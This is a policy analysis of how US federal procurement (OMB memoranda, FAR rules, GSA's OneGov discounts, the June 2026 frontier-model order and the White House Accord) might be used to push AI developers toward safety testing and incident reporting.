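# Government procurement as a lever for AI safety: the US policy debate

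## How the US government buys AI

Government procurement is the process by which a government buys goods and services from outside suppliers. US federal agencies use it to buy AI, from chatbots for office work to systems that help decide who receives a public benefit. Several of their suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models in the world. The policy debate is about whether the government should use its purchasing to get these suppliers to make their AI safer, for instance by buying only from companies that test their models, share the results and report failures.

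Figures for federal spending on AI are old, and they differ. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, puts the total for fiscal 2022 at over $2 billion. That figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index and covers contracts with private companies whose services rely on AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites $3.3 billion for the same year. Any total depends on how AI is defined, and the CDT report lists the lack of a common federal definition among the problems of buying it. Fiscal 2022 also ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither figure includes the products now at the centre of the debate.

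### Who does what

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues memoranda instructing agencies on how to use and buy AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls these memoranda "intermediate instruments", tools that turn general principles into procedures an agency can follow. The memoranda bind only agencies, so an instruction applies to a vendor only when a contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, writes it into a contract.

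The General Services Administration (GSA) is the main purchasing agency for civilian agencies. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which other agencies order commercial products. Since April 2025, its OneGov program has also negotiated a single government-wide price with each technology supplier. Those agencies decide what they need, place the orders and are responsible for how their staff use the products.

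Agencies often buy AI through another company rather than directly from the model's developer. Resellers sell the developer's licences, integrators build AI into larger systems, and cloud companies offer models on their platforms. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms while they waited for their own security accreditation, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* (2025). A safety duty in an agency's contract with a reseller binds the developer only if the reseller has to pass it on, an arrangement that lawyers call flow-down.

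Some agencies never buy AI separately. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government contracts law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that products such as Microsoft Copilot are often added to a software agreement the agency already has. To change the AI terms, the agency would have to reopen the whole agreement, which agencies rarely do.

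### One purchase from the Schedule

A department that wants ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, can buy it on terms GSA has already negotiated. In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the Schedule. A senior GSA official told FedScoop that the agency wanted models free from "ideological bias", which the president's order on "unbiased AI" also addresses.

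The department first decides what it wants the chatbot for. Under OMB's current rules, it brings together officials from purchasing, IT, privacy and other offices. They list the likely risks and make an initial judgement on whether staff will use the product in ways that could significantly affect someone's rights or safety.

The next step is security, which GSA covers in *Buy SI*, a guide for federal buyers last updated in November 2026 (SI is "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI). The guide says cloud suppliers must have an authorization from FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, or be in the process of getting one. The department's own officials must also approve the system for operation, and GSA advises them to build on another agency's approval where one exists. GSA also recommends a trial with a small group of users before any large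 purchase.

The department orders through a reseller. The GSA guide lists ChatGPT Enterprise at half off the usual charge for usage until December 2028, but buyers can't order it directly from the guide. Its entry is marked "Contact reseller", as are those for Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok. Of the chatbots listed, only Perplexity's has a link to GSA Advantage, GSA's online store.

The order carries the terms GSA accepted in the master agreement. Tillipman explains that an ordering agency has limited authority to change them. If the master agreement includes the vendor's acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product, the agency generally cannot override it. By the same logic, the agency would struggle to add a safety duty that GSA left out. A safety condition has its best chance when GSA negotiates the master agreement, months or years before most users of the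 product know they want the condition.

### The commercial-terms rule

Regulation also limits GSA's freedom to negotiate. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, covers commercial products, which are broadly those with uses not unique to government. Agencies must buy such products when they meet their needs, and must require contractors to build them into what they supply as far as practicable. The aim is to make federal buying resemble the ordinary marketplace. Schwabe's *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), which compares the old and new text, shows that both duties survived a rewrite of the FAR in August 2025.

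Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software* (2026), agencies buy commercial software under the same licence as the public, as long as that licence is lawful and meets the government's needs. Vendors generally do not have to provide technical information that they do not customarily give the public. Another provision of the codified FAR, reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile, bars contracting officers from adding terms that are inconsistent with customary commercial practice unless they obtain a waiver.

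These rules can make a typical safety condition hard to impose. Suppose an agency wants the full results of a vendor's red-teaming, the deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The vendor can usually keep those results as technical information if it does not normally release them. If other customers do not get a clause demanding them, the contracting officer may need a waiver to insist on one. The vendor can still agree to such a clause, but Tillipman notes that extra rights often cost extra money. Tillipman also argues that the public debate has wrongly concentrated on how commercial terms let vendors restrict the government's use of their products, when those terms also leave the government short of audit rights, transparency and protection against lock-in (dependence on a supplier that is expensive to leave).

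The rule has limits. The software provision makes an exception for the government's "needs", so an agency that cannot do its job without test results can argue that the exception applies. The government can also impose a term on all its suppliers at once, even if the term is not customary in commercial contracts. In April 2026 GSA told its purchasing staff to put a new clause on "DEI discrimination" into contracts, including those for commercial products. GSA's AI clause, in force since October 2026, is another government-specific term.

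The text of Part 12 is changing. Agencies are applying the rewritten version without waiting for formal rulemaking, through class deviations, which are approved departures from the purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. The Department of Commerce (2025) ordered its contracting officers to follow the new text and to stop using two standard commercial clauses. Defense buyers switched on February 1, 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. Formal rulemaking has now begun, and Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes the first proposed rules. Tillipman, writing a month after the defense switch, still treated the limit on non-customary terms as the working rule.

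### Negotiated agreements

One option for an agency that wants tailored terms is a negotiated purchase under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Part 15 gives the government the most latitude the FAR allows, including on transparency and usage rights. But the process is slow and requires many procedural steps, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

"Other transaction" agreements fall outside the FAR. Agencies use them for research, prototypes and some production, and the terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. In 2025 the Defense Department signed such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The combined ceiling of $800 million is large compared with the $2 billion that CDT cites for the whole government in 2022, though actual spending may be lower.

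The commercial-terms rule does not prevent the Pentagon from asking for red-teaming results in such an agreement, but it does not require the Pentagon to ask. Tillipman observes that an agency can use this flexibility to secure broad rights for itself, and a contractor can use it to add restrictions. Whether the agreement includes a safety term depends on whether either party wants it enough to concede something in return.

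### What OMB has told agencies to ask for

Two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, require OMB to guide agencies on AI and to align their AI contracts with that guidance. The Biden and Trump administrations each did so with two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it.

In 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) and *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18). On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced them with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). The White House (2025) described the change as removing "unnecessary bureaucratic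 restrictions". A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

The new memoranda keep more of the old ones than that language suggests.

| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
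| Testing before use | Required for those uses, with independent review | Required for those uses, with independent review |
| Testing during the contract | Vendors of rights- and safety-impacting systems must allow it, or share their own results | Much the same, but for AI contracts generally |
| Serious incidents | Vendor reports them, normally within 72 hours | No such term |
| Red-teaming results | Vendors of general-purpose generative AI must document them | No such duty |
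| People affected by a decision | Notice, human review, and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal |
| Origin of the product | No preference | Policy of buying American AI |

M-25-21 defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect areas such as civil rights, access to services, health, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to it, including an impact assessment, continued monitoring and training for the staff who operate it, and must stop using any system that does not comply. The memorandum adds an exemption for small, time-limited pilots that the agency's chief AI officer certifies. As in 2024, that officer can waive individual practices but must tell OMB and, in most cases, publish a summary of the reasons.

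Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on how it is used, so a very capable model that only drafts emails is not high-impact, however dangerous its other abilities. M-24-18 partly addressed this with a section on generative AI that applied whenever an agency bought a general-purpose system for wide use. Vendors had to document their testing, red-teaming (including any by outsiders) and what they had done about the problems found, in enough detail for the agency to reproduce the results where practicable. OMB encouraged agencies to ask about nine kinds of risk, the first of them information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. M-25-22 has no counterpart to the generative AI section.

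The 2025 text also dropped the incident term, which had required agencies, as far as practicable, to make vendors of rights- and safety-impacting systems disclose serious malfunctions promptly. Each agency decided what counted as serious. M-24-18 had also listed eight types of information for agencies to consider demanding, such as the origin of training data and performance for different demographic groups. The 2025 text refers only to "reasonable" documentation, enough to complete an impact assessment. It also narrows the 2024 rule that contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing test results, so that it now covers only disclosing them "internally".

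Other protections remained or became stronger. M-25-22 directs agencies to test any proposed AI system before they award a contract, to the greatest extent practicable, and to evaluate it afterwards with data that the vendor cannot see. Contracts must still bar vendors from training their commercial models on non-public government data without consent and guard against vendor lock-in. None of the four memoranda covers AI in national security systems, so they leave out much of the military's use of AI.

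The 2024 buying rules had almost no time to work. The incident term took effect in December 2024 and lasted four months. The red-teaming duty began to apply to solicitations (the government's formal requests for offers) in late March 2025, and OMB rescinded it eleven days later. M-25-22 covers only solicitations issued and contracts renewed from the end of September 2025. In August 2025, when GSA put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the Schedule, neither the 2024 contract terms nor those in M-25-22 applied to new solicitations.

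## The case for setting AI safety terms through federal contracts

Civil liberties advocates, a military researcher and OpenAI have all argued that agencies should attach safety conditions to the AI they buy. OMB's short-lived terms on red-teaming and incident reports were one version of this idea. Part of the appeal is speed, since an agency can change its requirements for suppliers without waiting for Congress to regulate them. The supporters disagree about which conditions to set and how to check that suppliers meet them.

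### What the proposals ask for

The AI Now Institute wanted agencies to ask first whether they needed AI at all. Commenting on guidance that OMB was drafting in December 2023, it called procurement a "key lever" for making AI accountable to the people it affects, but warned that a general push to adopt AI could waste money and cause harm. It argued that lawsuits over reckless adoption had sometimes cost agencies more than the technology saved, citing Michigan's settlement with people who alleged that the state had falsely accused them of unemployment fraud.

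AI Now expected agencies to rely on waivers to avoid the new safeguards, and asked for procedures to stop waivers from becoming routine. It also feared that federal buying would strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. It wanted vendors to let agencies move their data elsewhere free or at cost, and to make their products work with competitors' products.

The CDT report concentrates on the purchase itself. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues propose an "AI Responsibility Questionnaire" that agencies would send to vendors during market research. Agencies would use the answers to compare products, and vendors would learn from the questions what federal buyers expect. They also propose that agency lawyers review every AI contract and that the FAR refer to AI risks in its parts on planning, market research, privacy, information technology and quality assurance. They concede that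 the FAR amendments are not legally necessary, because agencies already have the power to ask vendors for this information.

CDT wants hands-on testing before the award because a bad contract is hard to end. The government usually sends several formal warnings before it terminates a contract for poor performance, and by then a public service may depend on the system. Testing also needs to continue after the award, since a model's accuracy can drift as conditions change. The standard federal system for rating contractors covers areas such as quality, schedule and cost, so CDT wants AI contracts to require regular performance reports. It also wants agencies to hire independent reviewers to check vendors' claims, much as NASA has an office that verifies systems for the rest of the agency.

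Schoemaker (2024), a US Air Force major writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more worried about the cost of checking. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* draws on two decades of federal cybersecurity rules and recommends sorting AI systems by risk and auditing only the riskier ones. Outside auditors could do the work, but the government would make the final decision. Schoemaker also argues that contracts should require vendors to report AI incidents and to let agencies share the reports. Many AI systems use the same datasets and pretrained models, so a failure in one can reveal a weakness in others.

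The Center for Data Innovation makes a more moderate proposal. It is a research centre of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Its *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* recommends a menu of standard AI terms that agencies could use or ignore, since a single set could not suit every purchase. The model is a set of European clauses that grew out of the city of Amsterdam's 2018 terms for buying algorithms, but the centre would not adopt all of them unchanged. For example, one clause has the supplier promise that its datasets are "free of errors and complete", which the centre considers often infeasible or unnecessary.

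The centre would have vendors measure accuracy and reliability, and agencies judge the effects in their own setting. Like AI Now, it wants more companies competing for federal work, but it would pursue this by making entry easier. It cites a GSA finding from 2021 that firms in Virginia and New York won about 87% of federal contracts for software that automates routine office tasks. In its view, those firms knew the purchasing system better and did not necessarily have the best products. Voluntary terms would save negotiating time and might help newcomers, but they would do little about a vendor that refuses to share test results, because the agency could leave that provision out.

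OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one of the strictest conditions. It would bar agencies from running any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) that has not had a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The proposed rules for public release are looser. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI has let CAISI and its predecessor test its models since 2024, so the purchasing ban would probably burden it less than a competitor that had not done so.

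Deciding what counts as an evaluation is difficult. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology as a commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the ban relies on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Experts have not agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the risk of losing control of it. Khan compares the problem to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. An agency that adopted OpenAI's ban now would have to choose its own test or accept the vendor's.

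### From one contract to a market standard

Supporters of using procurement to improve AI safety expect developers to sell the safer product to everyone, because they think keeping one version will be cheaper than making a separate one for the government. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes three ways a federal preference could become a standard for all customers.

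The most formal way to set safety terms through procurement is a statute that requires agencies to buy only products that meet a standard. Vendors who want federal business then comply. Congress has not passed such a statute for frontier-model testing.

The president can also act without Congress. An executive order leads to OMB memoranda, which purchasing officials turn into contract clauses, sometimes through class deviations. President Trump's order on "unbiased AI" followed this process. After OMB issued principles for applying it, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to insert an AI clause and warned that vendors who broke it could lose their contracts. GSA's own AI clause also began as a deviation, as Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

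The least visible route is an informal preference in a single purchase. An agency can reward a vendor for joining a testing programme, or consider participation when it decides whether a company is fit to hold the contract. A main contractor can also ask its suppliers to participate. None of this requires a new rule, and outsiders may learn of it only from scattered solicitations.

A preference can be a pass/fail condition or a scoring advantage. Suppose an agency wants to buy a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and it scores two bids out of 100. Only Vendor A has let the government test its model.

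| Invented bid | Vendor A (tested) | Vendor B (not tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 60 | 48 | 52 |
| Price, out of 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Government testing, out of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 82 | 79 |

A pass/fail testing requirement would eliminate Vendor B before anyone compares quality or price. If testing instead earns extra points, B can still compete, and would have won the contract with four more points for quality. Without them, B loses to a worse and more expensive product, so it has a reason to get its model tested before the next competition.

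Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because it changes what vendors do before anyone announces a requirement. Once most serious bidders have been through the testing, the agency can make it compulsory without losing many of them. A scoring advantage may also avoid the rule against non-customary commercial terms, since the agency rewards testing during the competition without having to require it in the contract. But this only works if there is a competition, and a department that orders a particular chatbot through a reseller may never hold one.

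### Reaching developers that never signed a federal contract

Flow-down, which extends contract terms to subcontractors, is the most direct way to reach a developer whose models agencies buy through other companies. The Department of Energy's clause on unbiased AI, for example, applies to subcontractors at every tier. A national security memorandum issued within days of the June 2026 order on frontier models directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the memorandum's AI policies. This includes companies that work for the agencies as subcontractors.

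Even without a flow-down clause, the main contractor has a reason to pass safety duties on to subcontractors. Contractors certify that they meet the terms of their contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Department of Energy describes compliance with its unbiased AI principles as "material" to award and payment, which would help the government argue materiality in court.

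An integrator that builds a claims-processing system on another company's model may promise the agency prompt reports of serious failures. It cannot keep that promise unless the developer tells it when the model fails, so it asks for the same duty in its agreement with the developer. Tillipman expects contractors to pass on duties of this kind, including cooperation with audits and limits on training models with government data.

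The argument is more convincing about the contractor's motive than about the developer's response. A large integrator may persuade a developer to accept new terms, but a small reseller of a popular chatbot has little bargaining power. If the developer refuses, the reseller can give up the federal sale or sign the contract anyway and carry the risk. If it signs, the government would have a safety term that does not bind the only company able to carry it out.

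### Accessibility, cloud security and defence contractors

The claim that federal terms spread through the market rests largely on three precedents, all older than the current AI debate.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress made the duty enforceable in 1998, and agencies had to comply from 2001. Vendors describe how their own products meet the requirements by filling in a standard form that the industry designed. Many agencies will not consider a bid without this form. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the Government Accountability Office, which rules on bid disputes, ruled against a company that had not submitted the form as instructed.

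According to Tillipman, other public bodies and private companies began to demand the same accessibility documents that federal agencies required, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain two. This is the clearest example of the effect AI safety advocates want, but Tillipman gives no figures for how many products changed or how much of the change came from federal buying. The documents also don't establish that software is accessible, so an agency that wants to know still has to test it.

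FedRAMP's review of cloud services is stricter. An independent assessor, paid by the vendor, checks the service against a federal list of security controls. The programme began in 2011 as OMB guidance and soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. This history is good evidence that a government framework can become a requirement. Schoemaker considers FedRAMP a workable model for AI because the assessor examines one product rather than a whole company. Neither Tillipman nor Schoemaker offers data on whether FedRAMP made cloud services safer for private customers.

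The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers defence contractors, took longer and met more resistance. It goes back to a 2010 executive order on protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors had to follow federal security standards by 2017, but the Pentagon at first let them vouch for their own compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they had not implemented many of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

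The Pentagon then proposed on-site inspections by outside auditors before companies could win contracts. Suppliers objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private auditors would be deciding who could bid for government work. After receiving some 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. By mid-2026 it was enforcing the scheme through a clause in defence contracts.

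According to Schoemaker, the Pentagon estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certificate. Across more than 80,000 companies, the difference is about $1.8 billion a year, excluding the cost of the security itself. But self-assessment had worked badly. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply but only 13% met the minimum requirements. AI developers would also be tempted to overstate their compliance, and an agency would probably find it harder to spot a false claim about a model's behaviour than a missing password rule.

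Schoemaker makes the broadest claim for purchasing power, arguing that it turned the federal cybersecurity framework into the "de facto standard" worldwide. The brief's source is a government summary of responses to a request for comments, which records what respondents thought but does not measure what companies did. The framework is also voluntary for private companies and separate from the security controls that defence contracts impose. Companies may have adopted it because it was free and useful. The three precedents are strong evidence that a purchasing term can change what federal suppliers do if someone checks compliance, but much weaker evidence that other customers will benefit.

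### The June 2026 order and the White House Accord

The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026 could test this argument. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials use a classified benchmark to judge the model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, but the White House shortened the period after the industry objected.

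Tillipman argues that procurement could make the process compulsory anyway. The main developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. They had also just seen a contract dispute with Anthropic grow into a government-wide ban on its products, which a court has temporarily blocked. Most agencies cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they would welcome a sign that someone else had. CAISI had already agreed in March to support evaluations for GSA's AI platform.

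A "covered" designation means that a model is capable enough to need special handling. It would be easy to misread as a seal of approval, which Tillipman stresses it is not. An agency that gave points for taking part would reward a developer for submitting its model, whatever the tests revealed. To buy safer AI, the agency would have to ask for more, such as the test results or evidence that the developer had fixed the problems.

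Secrecy makes it harder to set AI safety terms through federal contracts. The benchmark is classified, and the voluntary framework the companies accepted in August is unpublished, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework. Federal agencies must tell bidders in advance how they will judge proposals. An agency could announce points for taking part in the framework but could not explain in public what taking part involves. A losing bidder could challenge the announced criteria, but probably not the classified threshold behind them.

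Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass, but proposes publishing the standard and classifying only the threat details. CAISI would run the public part, accredited outside assessors would do much of the testing, and the NSA would contribute what it knows about threats in a confidential annex. The order instead gave the NSA the decision.

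On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is more specific about what a company should do. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team to check that they work. An external auditor would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee the arrangement. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Basu (2026) summed up the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

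Neither the June order nor the Accord makes its commitments a condition of selling to the government. Three weeks after the order, Tillipman described how agencies could use it but gave no example of a contract that already required participation. Mascellino mentions no contract condition in the Accord.

The Accord would be the easier of the two to put into a contract, because an agency could ask for the external auditor's findings without access to anything classified. Six of the largest AI companies have already agreed to the audits, so they would find it hard to call a request for the results unreasonable. Breaking the Accord carries no legal penalty today, but if it were part of a contract, a false statement about an audit could expose a vendor to a False Claims Act case. Contracting officers have had little encouragement to try this, however. Trump told reporters that the Accord was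 morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

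## GSA's low-price agreements and the government's ability to check what it buys

In August 2025, GSA made three of the best-known chatbots almost free to federal agencies. A year of ChatGPT Enterprise or Anthropic's Claude cost an agency $1, and Google charged 47 cents for Gemini. Each price covered a whole agency, whatever its size. OpenAI added training materials and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Anthropic offered technical help and opened its deal to Congress and the courts.

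GSA's main aim was fast adoption. When GSA announced the ChatGPT deal, its purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, said the agency was "making it easier for federal agencies to access powerful AI tools". Laura Stanton, now the acting purchasing chief, has since said that agencies "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". GSA also counts the low prices as a saving to taxpayers.

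### How much the agreements saved

By August 2026, OneGov had saved about $1.62 billion, according to a GSA official quoted in Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*. About $1.4 billion of that came from temporary discounts on AI. GSA later raised the total to $1.68 billion and said the AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

Neither GSA nor Government Executive explains how GSA calculated the saving. Dividing $1.4 billion by 3.5 million employees gives $400 per employee, which suggests that GSA compared the promotional price with a commercial price for everyone who had access. If so, the total includes licences that agencies would not have bought at full price, and the real saving is smaller. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, thinks the figure may be too low, because some agencies used OneGov prices to bargain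 for discounts on their own contracts.

Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people. That is the number of people with access, which may be higher than the number who use it. OpenAI reports over a million government users, but that total includes state and local employees.

### Dependence, privacy and the Ask Sage protest

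Some objections came within weeks. Edwards (2025), a researcher at Georgetown Law, argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the $1 deals would make the government dependent on a few companies. Edwards warned that a single breach at OpenAI or Anthropic could expose data from many agencies, and that the companies might keep the data or use it for other purposes. Edwards also pointed out that private companies do not have to meet the same standards as agencies under the Privacy Act and the Freedom of Information Act.

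GSA has partial answers to this. It said in 2025 that Claude for Government could handle sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP's "High" security level, and its 2026 agreement with OpenAI includes GSA's own terms for protecting government data. On dependence, GSA says it wants more AI companies to join OneGov. More suppliers would give agencies more alternatives but would not make switching easier.

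Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI products, tried to stop the deals by filing protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* reports the company's argument that the government must pay commercial prices for commercial products, and that $1 was not a commercial price. Ask Sage also objected that the agreements gave no price after the first year. It said ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without FedRAMP authorization, so agencies could not properly assess the risks. The company later protested the Gemini deal on similar grounds.

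GAO dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests in December 2025 without deciding any of this. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), ChatGPT had been on the Schedule contract of a reseller, Carahsoft, since June 2024. The $1 offer only changed Carahsoft's price list, and GAO does not generally review changes to existing contracts. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond a contract's original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder can use that exception. Ask Sage could not, because it sold its own products through Carahsoft and was therefore a supplier.

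The ruling leaves a gap in oversight. GSA can reprice a product for the whole government by modifying a reseller's contract, and a competing developer that sells through a reseller has no standing at GAO to object.

### Lock-in and the 2026 renewals

Tillipman objects that agencies will find it hard to leave a chatbot once the cheap year ends. Staff save projects in it, learn how it behaves and build their work around it, so an agency that switches has to undo all of that as well as pay for a replacement. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in and says that most people stay with a tool because moving is "such a pain".

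The vendor can charge more when switching is difficult. If moving would cost an agency $500,000 in retraining and lost time, its current vendor can charge almost $500,000 more than a rival before the agency gains by leaving. The FAR warns contracting officers about "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover the loss later. Tillipman predicted that agencies' leverage during the promotion would "not survive renewal", and urged them to secure their terms before then.

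GSA officials saw the bargaining position differently. Stanton argued that the government loses leverage when agencies buy separately, on different terms. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to offer prices based on actual use at renewal and to explain their costs clearly.

The first renewals came in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic switched to charging for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

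| Product | Promotional price | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges for 27 months from October 1, 2026 |
| Claude | $1 per agency, extended to the end of October 2026 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency, extended to November 15, 2026 | None announced by October 27 |

Tillipman and Smeltzer were right that costs would rise. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $10 worth of tokens a month at the normal price. At half price, the agency pays $600,000 a year for something that used to cost $1. If 500 of those employees start using $400 worth a month, the annual bill rises to nearly $1.8 million. The analyst firms Gartner and Forrester have warned that usage charges are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with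 Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

The terms are better than the lock-in argument suggests. GSA got large discounts for more than two years, with no minimum purchase, so an agency that wants to leave can stop using the product. Competition between the chatbots may have helped. The weak point is that the discounts are percentages. Neither GSA's account of the OpenAI deal nor Wilkinson's report on Anthropic's mentions a cap on the underlying price, so agencies could pay more if the companies raised that price.

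The renewals don't show whether agencies were free to choose, since an agency could have renewed because Claude was the best product or because switching was too much trouble. Telling which would take figures on how many agencies compared other products, how many switched and what switching cost them. Neither GSA nor the press reports on the renewals give these figures.

An agency can more easily refuse a bad price before a system is in use. The Army turned down a proposal to license targeting software for its new combat vehicles at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The licenses would have cost more than $500 million a year in total, on top of the cost of the vehicles.

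### Leverage at a price of $1

Buyers usually enforce contracts by withholding or reducing payment until the supplier fixes the problem. Under a $1 agreement, withholding the full price would cost the vendor $1. The False Claims Act is also weaker under such an agreement, because its triple damages are based on the government's loss. If a court measured that loss by the price paid, the damages would be $3, although the penalties for each false claim would still apply.

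The government keeps its other powers, including the power to end a contract whenever it chooses, which an ordinary customer often cannot do, as Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. But ending a chatbot contract takes the tool away from the agency's staff, and the more they rely on it, the less believable the threat to end the contract becomes. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. That report concerned military use outside OneGov, but office workers can become dependent in the same way.

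Excluding a vendor altogether is the harshest sanction, and it is far too drastic for a lapse such as a late incident report. President Trump ordered a government-wide ban on Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. The ban had nothing to do with a failed safety test or a broken promise to an agency, but it showed that a vendor can lose far more than the value of a $1 agreement.

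During the promotion, a vendor's main reason to keep agencies happy was the money it hoped to make later. If agencies were unhappy, it could lose the paid renewal, other federal work such as the Pentagon agreements, and some of its reputation with private customers. It is uncertain how much this matters to the largest developers. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of their revenue.

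GSA could have asked for safety terms in August 2025, when it was offering the companies access to millions of potential users. Its announcements say it got low prices, training and technical support, but don't mention test results or incident reports. Usage-based pricing has since restored some of agencies' financial leverage. An agency can now move part of its work to a rival without terminating a contract, and the first vendor immediately loses revenue. To use that leverage to improve safety, the agency has to be able to tell which product is safer.

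### Whether buyers can check vendors' claims

The best evidence on federal buyers is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA). GAO reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025 and also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to technical experts and found it hard to decide how to test AI. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, said well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet.

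The lack of expertise affected purchases from the start. VA officials buying a system to help process benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) officials who wanted AI to help draft plans for reducing disaster damage used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. They then found that its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award. OMB's memorandum M-25-22 tells agencies to keep evaluating AI after they buy it, but an agency that orders from an old contract may be unable to require the vendor's help.

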